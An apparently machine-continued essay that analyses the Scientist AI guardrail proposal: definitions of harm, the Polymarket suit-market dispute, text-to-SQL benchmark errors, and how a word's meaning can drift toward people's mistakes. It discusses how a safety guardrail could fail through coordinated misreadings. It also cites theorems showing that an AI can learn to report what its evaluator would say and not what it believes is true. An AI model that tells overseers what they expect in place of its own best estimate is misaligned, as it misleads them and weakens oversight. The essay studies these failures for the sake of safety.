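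The default level can depend on custom. A waiter who receives no tip may fall below the default in the United States, but not in a country where people don't expect to tip.

The second condition handles cases in which one cause acts just before another. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died either way, so a simple comparison of the outcomes with and without the heart attack shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues instead hold fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him. Under that assumption, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him.

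The guardrail rule compares how likely harm H is if the Scientist AI answers with how likely it is if the Scientist AI withholds the answer. If the user would get an equally harmful answer from another AI system, H is equally likely either way, so the rule releases the answer. This can be defended because withholding the answer would not prevent the harm. But if two systems follow this rule and each predicts that the other will answer, both may release the answer, even though they could have prevented the harm if both had withheld it.

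However, holding facts fixed can make a definition count a choice as harmful when it seems harmless. Richens and colleagues imagine an officer who could try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer does nothing, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. Beckers and colleagues' definition lets us hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire. A rescue would then have succeeded, so by this definition the officer harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

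The verdict can also depend on which alternatives the designers include. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car. It steers into a fence instead, injuring its driver, Bob, less severely than the collision would have. If the only other option was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative was worse. Bob claims he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If he is right, adding that option to the model makes the injury a strict harm. The Scientist AI's rule covers only releasing the number and abstaining, so it can't identify a third option, such as adding a warning, that would have been safer than either.

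### Lists of outcomes and written policies

Designers could avoid these comparisons by listing bad outcomes. Richens and colleagues quote the philosopher Harman, who counts causing pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death as harm. A list like this is easier to check than a claim about what would have happened, but it can miss some harms. Someone who steals half of a lottery winner's prize has harmed the winner, even though having half a jackpot isn't a bad state. The list can also count helpful acts as harmful, since a vaccination causes pain.

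A written policy can add exceptions for such cases, but a longer policy doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts. Its rules may conflict, as the rules about slurs did in the 2026 study of detailed labeling definitions.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list the use of written policies as another open problem. They consider it impractical for people to label enough examples of what a policy forbids. They suggest that the model learn to interpret the policy's sentences and represent any ambiguity as a probability distribution over formal interpretations.

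The verdict could then change with small differences in wording. Suppose an editor revises the climber policy, and the weight of the broad reading falls from 0.2 to 0.1. With the same risks as before, the average falls from 6.8% to

0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.039

A system with a simple 5% risk threshold would have withheld the answer under the old wording but would release it under the new one, even though the danger to the climber is the same. A rule that uses the worst reading would still give 30%, so it is less sensitive to rewording as long as the broad reading remains plausible.

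Designers can check for this problem before deployment by writing several versions of H that they consider equivalent and comparing the guardrail's decisions on the same queries. If the decisions differ, comparing the Predictor's risk estimates under each reading would show whether it weights the readings differently across versions or estimates the risk itself inconsistently. If the weights differ, the designers have to decide which reading they meant.

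## Stating questions precisely: resolution criteria and formal query languages

People can settle much of a question's meaning before a model answers it. They can write down what will count as "yes", as forecasting platforms do, or they can translate the question into a formal language, such as logic or a database query language.

### Writing down what counts as "yes"

On a forecasting platform, people predict or bet on future events. Each question has resolution criteria, rules fixed in advance for what will count as "yes" and "no", so that the platform can decide afterwards who was right.

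Take the question of whether the United States will have a recession in 2027. Someone drafting criteria for it would have to decide:

1. what counts as a recession, such as two quarters in a row of falling economic output
2. whether both quarters have to be in 2027
3. whose figures to use
4. whether to use the first figures or later revisions
5. who decides if the source stops publishing or its figures are unclear

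The last item is the fallback judge. On Metaculus, staff resolve most questions and can annul one whose criteria no longer make sense. On Manifold, the person who wrote the question usually decides. Polymarket, a betting site, leaves disputes to holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit, and others can dispute it by putting down their own deposit. If the dispute continues, the token holders vote.

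### The Zelenskyy suit market

In May 2025, Polymarket opened a market called "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" The Ukrainian president usually appeared in military-style clothes. The rules appear in *The Fraudulent Resolution of the Polymarket “Zelenskyy Suit” Market*, an anonymous document that argues for "Yes". The answer would be "Yes" if someone photographed or filmed Zelenskyy in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025, and "No" otherwise. The source for deciding this would be "a consensus of credible reporting". The rules also specified the time zone, but they didn't define "suit".

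In late June, Zelenskyy came to a NATO summit in a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt. 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* reports that a community-run Polymarket account posted that he was in a suit. The Defiant's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet* reports that the BBC and Reuters also called it a suit. Some bettors thought the outfit wasn't formal enough, and UMA had already ruled that a similar one he wore in Rome in May was not a suit.

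The market first resolved to "Yes", but the outcome flipped after nine days and several disputes, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. The vote in the 4 July dispute was 93.25% for "No", 5.44% for "Yes", 1.30% for "not yet" and 0.02% for "unknown / 50-50", according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. The final ruling, on 8 July, was "No".

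At least $138 million of the $242 million traded in this market changed hands in the last six days, when the market should already have been settled. The photographs had been public for days by then, so traders were mostly betting on how the voters would interpret one word.

"Yes" shares, which would pay $1 each if "Yes" won, never cost more than 20 cents in the final period. Someone who was sure that Zelenskyy had worn a suit could still have refused to pay 20 cents, because the May ruling suggested that the voters would disagree. The price therefore doesn't show how likely traders thought it was that he had worn one. The market combined three questions: whether the outfit was a suit, whether credible news outlets agreed that it was, and whether the token holders would vote "Yes".

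In Craig's reporting for DL News, UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, defends the system by arguing that voters have a strong incentive to follow Polymarket's rules. But that incentive doesn't help them decide what counts as a "suit" if the rules don't define the word. The voters are also anonymous, as Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) points out, so outsiders can't easily check whether any of them had bet on the outcome.

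Even a definite rule needs a judge to apply it. Craig describes a $7 million market from March 2025 on a mineral deal between Ukraine and the United States. It resolved to "Yes" although the two countries had not officially agreed on a deal.

Polymarket could have prevented much of the suit dispute by testing the criteria on existing photographs. Someone classifying a few of Zelenskyy's earlier outfits would soon have noticed that the criteria needed to specify whether the jacket and trousers had to match, or whether a tie was necessary.

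### Measurable stand-ins

Clear criteria can replace the question people care about with one that is easier to settle. Suppose a question defined a US recession as two consecutive quarters in which the economy shrank. It would have resolved to "yes" in 2022, because early figures showed the economy shrinking in each of the first two quarters. But the committee of economists that dates US recessions never declared one for that year. The government later revised the second-quarter figure to show slight growth, which would have changed the answer to "no".

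A forecast for the stand-in can still help someone who cares about the committee's verdict. Write C for "the criterion is met" and E for "the committee declares a recession". Then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(not C) × P(E | not C)

If a model gives the criterion a probability of 0.30, and the committee would declare a recession in 80% of the cases that meet it and 5% of those that don't, the result is

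0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.275

Here the stand-in's probability is close to the one the user wants, but the suit market shows that the two can be far apart. Even if the ordinary meaning of "suit" covered the NATO outfit, the right forecast for the ruling was below 0.2.

It is safest to ask a latent-truth world model about the criterion and the original claim separately. If the two answers differed widely, the user would have reason to think the criterion is a poor substitute for the claim. A forecasting platform can't do this as easily, because it has to pay out on a single result.

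### From English to a database query

Semantic parsing means translating a sentence into a formal expression that a computer can evaluate. The most common kind today translates questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, examine a question about which driver in the French Grand Prix was slowest on the third lap. A system could translate it as follows:

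1. Match the words to the database. "French Grand Prix" is a name in the table of races, and the table of lap times has columns for the driver, the lap and the time.
2. Build a logical form: the driver *d* with the largest value of time(*d*, *r*, 3), where *r* is a race called "French Grand Prix".
3. Write this in SQL.
4. Run the SQL on the database and return the result.

A simplified version of the SQL is:

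```
SELECT driverId
FROM lapTimes JOIN races USING (raceId)
WHERE lap = 3 AND races.name = 'French Grand Prix'
ORDER BY time DESC
LIMIT 1
```

This query combines the two tables, keeps the third laps from the right races, sorts them by time from largest to smallest, and returns the driver in the first row. It looks correct, and the test's reference answer is essentially the same query.

But suppose one driver took 1:45.200 and another took 11:00.365. The database stores these times as text, so it sorts them character by character. Both start with "1", but the next character is a colon in 1:45.200 and a "1" in 11:00.365, and a colon sorts after "1". The database therefore treats 1:45.200 as larger, and the query returns the faster driver.

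Running the query on the original data would not have revealed this mistake, because the result was the same either way. Jin and Zhu exposed it by adding a made-up driver with an 11-minute lap. They also found that the English question was ambiguous. It could be about one year's race or every French Grand Prix in the database, and it was also unclear whether to return the driver's name or ID number.

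The SQL query has an exact meaning, which is why a computer can run it. The mistake was assuming that "largest value in the time column" meant the same as "slowest".

### Scores on text-to-SQL tests

Early systems each covered one subject. In the early 1970s, LUNAR answered geologists' questions about Moon rocks, and in the 1990s researchers trained parsers on GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography. Larger tests followed. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes Spider, a 2018 test with 10,181 questions about 200 databases, in which systems have to answer questions about databases they haven't seen before.

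BIRD, from 2023, uses larger and messier databases. Many of its questions come with a note that explains a term, for example by giving the column and value that identify an account's owner. On the leaderboard in BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, ChatGPT in March 2023 got 39.3% of the test questions right with these notes and 26.8% without them. An IBM system in May 2024 got 67.9% with them and 57.1% without.

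Scores have since risen much further. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) report in *MEM-SQL* that the AskData system scored 83.4% on BIRD's test set. Human data engineers and database students scored 92.96%. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Putting Task Expertise into RL* that leading general models such as Claude Fable 5 can score in the mid-80s. They also trained a single model to exceed human accuracy, partly by having experts check its training data.

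Progress was even faster on Spider 2.0, which uses company databases that often have more than 1,000 columns. GPT-4o solved 86.6% of the original Spider tasks but only 10.1% of the Spider 2.0 tasks, according to XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*. By May 2026, the best system scored 90.3% on a version called Spider 2.0-Snow.

These scores measure agreement with reference answers, and many of the reference answers are wrong. Jin and Zhu checked 498 examples from BIRD's development set and found errors in 263 of them, or 52.8%. They also found errors in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples whose reference queries were public in August 2025, or 62.8%. (The Spider team updated its reference queries that October, so the 90.3% may rest on better ones.)

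Many of the errors in BIRD were mistakes about what a word or column meant:

| What the question asked about | What the reference query used | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils in grades 1 to 12 | Enrollment in "K-12" | K-12 includes kindergarten |
| A patient's age | The current year minus the birth year | This can be a year too high before the patient's birthday |
| Posts by a user | Posts the user had ever edited | The user may not have written them |
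| Drivers who finished a race | Only drivers on the same lap as the leader | Drivers who finish a lap or more behind also count |

In 78 of the 263 faulty examples, the question itself was ambiguous. For instance, the "doctor's diagnosis" in one question could refer to a column called "Diagnosis" in either of two tables in the database.

Correcting the errors also changed which systems looked best. Jin and Zhu tested 16 systems on 100 BIRD questions and corrected 48 of the questions or their reference answers. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. The rankings on the original and corrected questions had a correlation of only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order.

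### Requests with more than one translation

A text-to-SQL system usually returns one query, even when the request has several readings. AMBROSIA, a dataset from Saparina and Lapata (2024), pairs ambiguous requests with a SQL query for each reading. The leading models of the time rarely produced a correct query for every reading.

Suppose a database records that gym A offers yoga and boxing, and gym B offers yoga and cycling. A user who asks, "Which classes does every gym offer?" may want the classes that all the gyms have in common, which is just yoga, or a list of classes for each gym. The query for either reading runs without an error, so if the system picks the wrong one, no error message will reveal it. A newer test, *BIRD-INTERACT*, lets models ask a simulated user clarifying questions.

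A company could also store queries that someone has checked. Wang and colleagues tested this with 1,600 requests based on 823 verified queries. Their system saves whole queries, reusable parts of queries, and links between ordinary terms and columns. For example, it links "lap time" to a column that stores the time as a number of milliseconds, which avoids the sorting mistake in the French Grand Prix query.

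The stored material raised average accuracy across six models from 37.1% to 50.0%. But accuracy fell from 56.7% to 29.7% when a request needed parts of several earlier queries. So a system may still combine parts incorrectly even when the meaning of each part has been checked.

### Reading sentences into a formal world model

The Probabilistic Worldbuilding Model has to build its own collection of facts by reading English, whereas a database already contains its facts in a formal language. Saparov and Mitchell (2021), in *Towards General Natural Language Understanding with Probabilistic Worldbuilding*, describe the model as fully symbolic, meaning that people can read each of its beliefs as a logical formula. It resembles a small latent-truth world model because it uses Bayes' rule to infer the facts behind the sentences.

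The model assumes that sentences arise in three steps. The world has a theory T, which is a list of logical formulas. Each sentence expresses a formula that someone could prove from T. The speaker then puts that formula into English. To understand a text, the program works backwards:

1. A parser finds the most probable formulas for a sentence. For "Alex wrote a book", the formula is roughly "There is something named Alex, there is a book, and there is a writing event that links them." It leaves open which Alex the sentence is about.
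2. The program looks for a proof of the formula and adds new facts to the theory where the proof needs them. For "Bob is a mammal", it could add that fact directly, or add "Bob is a cat" if it already believes that cats are mammals.
3. It repeatedly proposes small changes, such as replacing a single fact with a general rule or merging two events into one. It tends to accept changes that make the theory and proofs more probable.

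Write πᵢ for the proof of the *i*-th formula. The program then searches for theories and proofs with a high value of

**P(T) × P(π₁ | T) × P(π₂ | T) × …**

The prior P(T) favors short theories and rules out contradictory ones. It also makes it unlikely that two things share a name. Otherwise, "Bill is a bird" and "Bill is not a bird" could both be true if they referred to different Bills.

The parser also uses the theory to choose between readings:

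P(formula | sentence, T) ∝ P(sentence | formula) × P(formula | T)

This favors readings that fit what the program already treats as true. It works better for statements by informed people than for questions, because people often ask about claims that turn out to be false.

Saparov and Mitchell wrote most of the grammar by hand and trained the parser on 55 labeled sentences, mostly about astronomy, plus short lists of nouns, adjectives and verbs. They then tested the program on two sets of questions about other subjects.

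The first set came from ProofWriter, a collection of short logic puzzles in simple English. In one puzzle, the switch is on, and the circuit is complete if it has the switch and the switch is on. The circuit is also complete if it does *not* have the switch. The question is whether the circuit is complete. In classical logic it is, because the circuit either has the switch or doesn't. ProofWriter uses intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that one of the two must be true, so its answer is "unknown".

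On 5,270 questions, the program scored 93.4% with classical logic and 100% with intuitionistic logic. The English was the same both times, so fixing a question's answer requires choosing the rules of inference as well as translating the question into a formula.

The second set, FictionalGeoQA, has 600 questions about invented places. One passage gives the lengths of three rivers and states that rivers shorter than 400 kilometers are not major. The program must apply this definition to work out which rivers are not major. The table compares its accuracy with that of UnifiedQA, a neural language model of the time.

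| Questions | Worldbuilding program | UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|
| All 600 | 43.1% | 33.8% |
| With a definition of a word like "major" | 33.3% | 7.3% |
| With words that have several meanings | 34.4% | 32.8% |
| With negation | 23.5% | 14.7% |
| With counting | 0% | 20.0% |

The program did much better at using definitions, which is necessary for fixing the meaning of a vague word. But it still got most of these questions wrong, partly because its parser could handle only 79.8% of the examples. UnifiedQA is also far weaker than current language models.

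The program also reads each sentence separately, so it can't work out what "it" or "they" refers to in an earlier sentence. Checking the whole theory for contradictions becomes too slow as the theory grows, and the search can get stuck on a poor explanation.

It also treats every sentence it reads as true. If it read both "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is round", it would have to find a theory in which both are true, perhaps with two planets called "Earth". To avoid this, it would need something like the Scientist AI's contextualization.

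### Controlled English and formal specifications

Most people can't check a logical formula, so some researchers use a controlled language, a restricted form of English in which each sentence has only one meaning. Researchers at the University of Zurich developed the best-known one, Attempto Controlled English. A program can translate its sentences into logic.

For example, "A customer inserts a card with a code" could mean that the card has a code or that the customer uses a code to insert it. In Attempto, a phrase like "with a code" always modifies the verb, so the sentence has only the second meaning. Someone who wants the first has to write "A customer inserts a card that has a code."

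This removes the ambiguity for the computer but not for every reader, because the sentence still looks like ordinary English. Someone who doesn't know the rule may approve the sentence with the wrong meaning in mind. A system that translated users' questions into controlled English would therefore need to explain its choices, for instance by showing both versions of the sentence about the card.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, proposes using formal languages to make AI systems safe. The proposal has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right. The proof can be perfect and still fail to protect people if the specification doesn't mean what its writers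 intended. (The same difficulty affects definitions of harm for a guardrail.)

Mathematics has a simple example of such a mismatch. In the main library for the proof checker Lean, dividing any number by zero gives zero. This convention is convenient for programmers and causes no contradictions. But it makes a formal version of "Some real number *x* satisfies 1/*x* = 0" provable, with *x* = 0, even though the English claim is false. Lean checks that the proof is correct, but not that the formula matches the English.

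### Checking the translation

Researchers have begun to build separate systems for that check. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, tested two methods. One translates the SQL back into English and compares the result with the original request. The other runs the SQL on small, made-up datasets and checks whether the results match the request.

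These methods flagged 64% of the errors of a leading text-to-SQL system. If that system got 15% of its queries wrong, and they never rejected a correct query, about 6% of the queries that passed would still be wrong. Alrashed and colleagues propose that the system should decline to answer when a check fails, so that the user learns about the problem. They also audited three text-to-SQL tests and found that more than two-thirds of the apparent failures came from flawed reference answers.

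Jin and Zhu's checker, which uses OpenAI's o3 model, examines a query step by step, running smaller queries on the database. On the BIRD examples, human experts agreed with 83% of its error reports. It also found 85.7% of the 161 errors that another team of experts had reported.

A check on a translation can repeat the translation's mistake. Suppose a model interprets "K-12" as grades 1 to 12. It translates a question about grades 1 to 12 into a query about K-12 enrollment, then translates the query back into a question about grades 1 to 12. The two questions match because the model made the same mistake twice. Testing the query on made-up data would reveal the error only if the data included children in kindergarten and the expected answer left them out.

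Comparing results can also be misleading, because two queries with different meanings may return the same rows. Zhu and colleagues note that this causes a problem in training, where a model can earn a reward for a wrong query that happens to give the right result. A system with two candidate translations could instead search for a small example on which they disagree, like the made-up driver with the 11-minute lap. A user who can't read SQL could then choose between the translations by saying which of two drivers was slower.

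### Terms that still need a meaning

The suit market's question is easy to write as a formula:

∃*t* ∃*x* [22 May ≤ *t* ≤ 30 June 2025 ∧ Suit(*x*) ∧ Wears(Zelenskyy, *x*, *t*)]

In words, Zelenskyy wears a thing *x* at some time *t* in the period, and *x* is a suit. Bettors on both sides could have accepted this formula, because they disagreed only about what "Suit" applies to.

Replacing "Suit" with a definition helps, but the terms in the definition may need defining too. If a suit is a jacket and trousers made of the same cloth, someone may ask whether a particular garment is a jacket or a shirt. In practice, the question's writer can stop defining terms once everyone would classify the likely cases the same way. For a market on Zelenskyy's clothes, the definition needs to cover a few kinds of military-style jacket and can ignore most other borderline cases. Knowing where to stop is harder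 when a question will apply to situations nobody has foreseen.

Formal languages would solve even less of this problem for the Scientist AI than for a database. The query language that Bengio and colleagues define has no operation for "every", so a claim about "every river" has to be a single statement, whose meaning the Predictor must learn. They also note that the model has to learn which differently written programs are equivalent.

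A formal translation can also hide doubt that the system should report. Suppose a user asks which of two schools has more pupils in grades 1 to 12, and the database has only one enrollment column:

| | Enrollment column | Kindergarten pupils, not recorded in the database |
|---|---|---|
| School A | 520 | 60 |
| School B | 500 | 20 |

School A has more pupils in grades 1 to 12 if the column leaves out kindergarten, but school B has more, by 480 to 460, if the column includes it. If the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the column leaving out kindergarten, and has the kindergarten numbers from another source, it should also assign 0.8 to school A having more. But a SQL query that compares the two enrollment figures returns "School A".

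A system can preserve this doubt by treating each formal translation as a possible reading and applying the formula that weighs readings. Here, one translation uses the enrollment column as it is, and the other subtracts the kindergarten pupils. A computer can calculate each result exactly, but the weights still have to come from a model of what people, including those who built the database, mean by their words.

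## How a misread question can return opinion instead of truth

From the 1920s until 1956, biology textbooks said that human cells have 48 chromosomes, but the correct number is 46. Suppose someone trains a latent-truth world model on records from before 1956 and asks for the probability that human cells have 48 chromosomes. The model should weigh all the evidence, including what people saw through microscopes. But if it interprets the sentence to mean that biologists agree on 48, it will output about 0.99. That is an accurate probability that biologists agree, but the user can't tell from the number that it answers a different question.

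Contextualization is meant to prevent this by recording what people say separately from what is true. The separation can still fail if the pipeline records a false claim as a fact, if sentences in factual syntax come to mean that people generally agree with a claim rather than that it is true, or if a word's meaning expands to include things people wrongly apply it to.

### A false claim recorded as fact

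A thousand textbooks that say "48", recorded as communication acts, leave the true number open. A single record in factual syntax doesn't. The posterior treats every record in the dataset as true, so if the pipeline enters "Human cells have 48 chromosomes" as a fact, then

Pₙ(48) = P₀(48 | 48 and the rest of the data) = 1

Bengio and colleagues assume that only true statements enter the dataset, and they rely on contextualization to ensure this. Their formal model therefore cannot represent a record as a mistake, so no other evidence can lower the probability it gives a recorded statement.

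The false record can also distort what the sentence means, because the model has to reconcile the record with the rest of the data. Suppose the data include 20 microscope counts of 46, and each count is 99 times as likely if the number really is 46 as if it is 48. Keeping the ordinary meaning of the sentence then adds 20 × log₂ 99, or about 133 bits, to the description of the data, because the model has to treat all 20 counts as errors. The model could avoid this by taking the sentence to mean that 48 is the accepted number. If that change of meaning takes 30 bits to describe, it saves about 100 bits overall. With enough false records of this kind, the shortest explanation could be a general rule that sentences phrased as facts report accepted views.

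The risk depends on how designers choose their facts. When Rob Wiblin interviewed Bengio for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he suggested building a quick prototype in which language models would pick out a set of verified facts, starting with things that "99.9% of people would agree with". Bengio called the overall suggestion "exactly the plan", but said the mathematical guarantees probably wouldn't apply to such an early system.

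Choosing facts this way would keep out most false claims. But nearly every record in factual syntax would then be both true and generally accepted, so the model couldn't learn from these records to distinguish truth from general acceptance.

### When "true" becomes "generally accepted"

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove two theorems about a similar failure. In their setup, an evaluator grades an AI's answers and must guess when the truth is hidden. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, any AI that earns the best possible grades in all conditions will give the evaluator's answers instead of its own best guesses. If the AI can't predict the mistakes, it may still do best by saying what it thinks is true.

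The second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. For example, an engineer might correctly label every piece of code in the training set but miss subtler bugs in other code. An AI that predicts whether code works and an AI that predicts what the engineer would say would get the same grades in training. If the training method does not favor one equally capable AI over another, it may produce either one.

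Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to the Scientist AI, but they apply only loosely. Nobody grades the Predictor's answers, since its target is the posterior. The closest thing to an evaluator is whoever decides which claims to record as facts. The Scientist AI's prior also favors shorter explanations among those that are equally good. The theorems assume that each question clearly refers to one variable that the AI and its users share. For the Scientist AI, the danger is that the Predictor reports its actual probability for a variable other than the one the user meant.

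Ordinary English gives a model good reasons to separate truth from acceptance. People often write sentences like "Many people think bulls hate the color red, but they don't." If stating a claim meant only that people generally accept it, these sentences would contradict themselves. Bengio also told 80,000 Hours that reasoning about what is true gives a strong advantage in prediction.

A model that has learned English well is therefore unlikely to switch completely from truth to acceptance. The evidence is weaker for mistakes nobody has noticed. No biologist in 1940 wrote, "Most of us think the number is 48, but it isn't," so the model would have to generalize from known misconceptions to unknown ones.

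### When a word absorbs people's mistakes

A change in the meaning of a single word is harder to rule out. Pyrite, or fool's gold, is a brassy yellow mineral made of iron and sulfur. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 records in which a miner looks at a sample and says whether it is gold. A laboratory has also measured what each sample is made of. The miners are right about 9,900 samples. The other 100 are the only pyrite in the collection, and the miners call them all gold.

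If the model treats these mistakes as random noise, it has to encode which statements are wrong. This takes

10,000 × (−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99) ≈ **808 bits**

But if "gold" means "gold or pyrite", all 10,000 statements are correct and no bits are needed to encode errors. If the broader meaning takes 30 extra bits to describe, the total description is still 778 bits shorter, which makes this meaning about 10^234 times as likely as the noise explanation. Even three pyrite samples would be enough to favor it, since encoding three errors in 10,000 as noise takes about 39 bits.

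This happens only because the mistakes follow a pattern. If the miners had mislabeled 100 samples with nothing in common, a meaning that covered exactly those samples would have to list them, which takes about as many bits as encoding the errors as noise. Krestnikov's largest model likewise favored the truth over random errors but not over a consistent false rule.

The same arithmetic can lead to the right meaning, as it did for "dry" wine. In 1863 the chemist Alexis Damour showed that people had been using the word "jade" for two different minerals. People kept calling both minerals jade, so the broader meaning was correct for that word. The broader meaning is wrong for "gold", because miners who learn that a sample is pyrite take back their claim that it was gold. Before such a discovery, records of what people call things can look the same in both cases.

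A model can also explain the miners' statements without changing the meaning of "gold". It can have one variable for what a sample is made of and another for what miners will call it, and learn that miners who judge by eye mistake pyrite for gold. Suppose this takes 40 bits, because the model has to describe how the mistake happens:

| Explanation | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| "Gold" means gold, and miners make random mistakes | 808 |
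| "Gold" means gold or pyrite, and miners are always right | 30 |
| "Gold" means gold, and miners mistake pyrite for it | 40 |

The explanation with the correct meaning and a predictable mistake starts 10 bits behind the one with the broader meaning, so it is about 1,000 times less likely. Corrections can reverse this. If a miner is nine times as likely to withdraw a claim after a laboratory test when the claim was a mistake, each withdrawal would provide 3.2 bits of evidence for the correct explanation, and ten would put it about 22 bits ahead.

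Even then, the model has to determine which variable a question refers to. "This sample is gold" could refer to the variable for what the sample is made of or the variable for what miners will call it. Swapping the variables' names wouldn't change how well the model predicts the laboratory results or the miners' labels, so compressing those records doesn't determine which variable the sentence refers to. Requirement 4.6 makes the Explainer propose "This sample is gold" whenever a miner says so, but both variables help to explain the miner's words, and the variable for what miners will call the sample does so more directly.

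Sentences that point out a mistake can help to fix what a word means. "The miner called it gold, but it isn't gold" makes sense only if "gold" means something other than what miners call gold. People have written plenty of sentences like this about pyrite, but none about mistakes that nobody has discovered, which people would most want a truth-judging model to reveal.

Designers could also add records in factual syntax, such as "Sample 17 is not gold", for samples that people tend to get wrong. This works where a laboratory can check the answer, but in many subjects nearly all the records are communication acts.

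### Why training may not correct the error

Suppose the posterior has learned that "gold" includes pyrite, so it gives a piece of pyrite a probability of 0.99 of being gold. Since the posterior is the training target, a Predictor that answers 0.99 has no loss on this query, while a Predictor that gives a better answer, such as 0.01, does. If the objective used relative entropy, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the loss for the better answer would be

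0.99 log₂(0.99 / 0.01) + 0.01 log₂(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 6.5 bits

More training would move the Predictor toward the mistake. More data of the same kind wouldn't help either, because each new piece of pyrite that a miner calls gold is further evidence that "gold" has the broader meaning, rather than that the miners' labels contain random noise.

Bengio and colleagues state their safety guarantee relative to the posterior, and say that their theorems don't establish whether the posterior adequately accounts for the relevant hazards.

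### Are only coordinated errors dangerous?

In Appendix C.4 of their paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that even if some meanings did drift, isolated misreadings would not be dangerous, because serious harm would require many mistaken safety judgments that fit together. Such combinations of errors should be rare among Predictors with similar training losses, and nothing in training rewards a misreading for letting harm past the guardrail.

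The appendix also argues that when the data only weakly fix a meaning, the Predictor should be uncertain, which should make the guardrail more cautious. This helps only if the model really is uncertain, but in the gold example, a 10-bit advantage was enough for the model to assign about 99.9% probability to the wrong meaning.

In the paper's mental-health chatbot example, harming 100 users would take 10,000 errors. If the errors were independent and 1% of Predictors made each one, the share of Predictors making all of them would be 10^(−20,000), which illustrates how rare a coordinated pattern might be.

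Errors about the meaning of a word are far from independent. Suppose "severe mental-health harm" comes to mean harm that a clinician has diagnosed, because clinicians wrote most of the records that use the phrase. Someone who never sees a clinician then can't count as severely harmed, so the guardrail could approve every message to that person. If none of the 100 users sees a clinician, and a share *s* of Predictors have this misreading, the share that make all 10,000 errors is

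***s* + (1 − *s*) × 10^(−20,000) ≈ *s***

Even if only one Predictor in a million has the misreading, this is 10^19,994 times the original figure. The errors occur together because every check uses the same phrase, even if no part of the system aims at harm.

The theorem still holds, because it doesn't assume independence and its bound uses the actual share of dangerous Predictors. But when one misreading can cause all the errors, the 10^(−20,000) figure is no reason to expect that share to be small.

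According to Appendix B of the paper, the estimate in its geometric version of the rarity argument can fail if Predictors can vary widely in the harmful direction without much effect on their loss. A misread word could be such a case. Semantic anchoring relies on the model using one representation of a word everywhere, so an error in that representation affects every check that contains the word.

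Bengio and colleagues grant that a systematic collapse of meaning aligned with the harmful event, H, would be dangerous, but argue that such a misreading would generally make it hard for a Predictor to stay consistent across paraphrases, entailments and contradictions, and that the training objective penalizes inconsistency. For example, "The user has become too depressed to work or leave the house" should imply that the user has suffered severe mental-health harm. A Predictor that gives the first claim a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.05 breaks the rule that a claim can't be more probable than something it implies.

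This is a good answer if the posterior interprets the phrase correctly and only the Predictor misinterprets it. But if the posterior has also learned that severe harm must be diagnosed, the first claim doesn't imply the second under the posterior, so the Predictor can give both answers without any loss.

The paper's definition of a dangerous Predictor would miss this case too, because it measures danger with the posterior's own probability of H. If the posterior doesn't count undiagnosed users as harmed, a Predictor that allows such harm may not be classed as dangerous. The paper also assumes that the posterior's own guarded answers would be safe enough, but it measures their safety with the same probability.

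Appendix C.4 lists inadequate semantic coverage as one possible cause of a harmful misreading. For errors that the posterior shares, the safety argument therefore depends on the untested assumption that the model has learned what H means.

### What consistency tests can find

Bengio and colleagues have proposed, but not run, tests of meaning that use paraphrases, translations, contradictions, entailments and minimal pairs, which are queries that differ in a single respect. They also suggest testing topics on which the training data contain mostly communication acts, and inspecting the statements that the Explainer proposes.

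Suppose a model for which "gold" includes pyrite gives a pyrite sample a probability of 0.99 for "This sample is gold". It would pass most of these tests:

| Test | Second query | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "This is a sample of gold" | 0.99 | Passes |
| Translation | "Esta muestra es oro" | 0.99 | Passes, if Spanish-speaking miners make the same mistake |
| Contradiction | "This sample is not gold" | 0.01 | Passes, because the two answers add up to 1 |
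| Minimal pair | "A miner will say that this sample is gold" | 0.99 | Looks normal unless the tester knows it is pyrite |
| Entailment | "This sample is denser than lead" | 0.01 | Fails, because gold is denser than lead |

The entailment test works because it connects the word to density, which people can measure, and pyrite is less than half as dense as lead. A paraphrase such as "This sample is made of the element with atomic number 79" could reveal the problem for the same reason. Comparing the model's meanings with those of an ordinary language model, as Bengio suggests, might not reveal it if that model had learned the word from the same miners.

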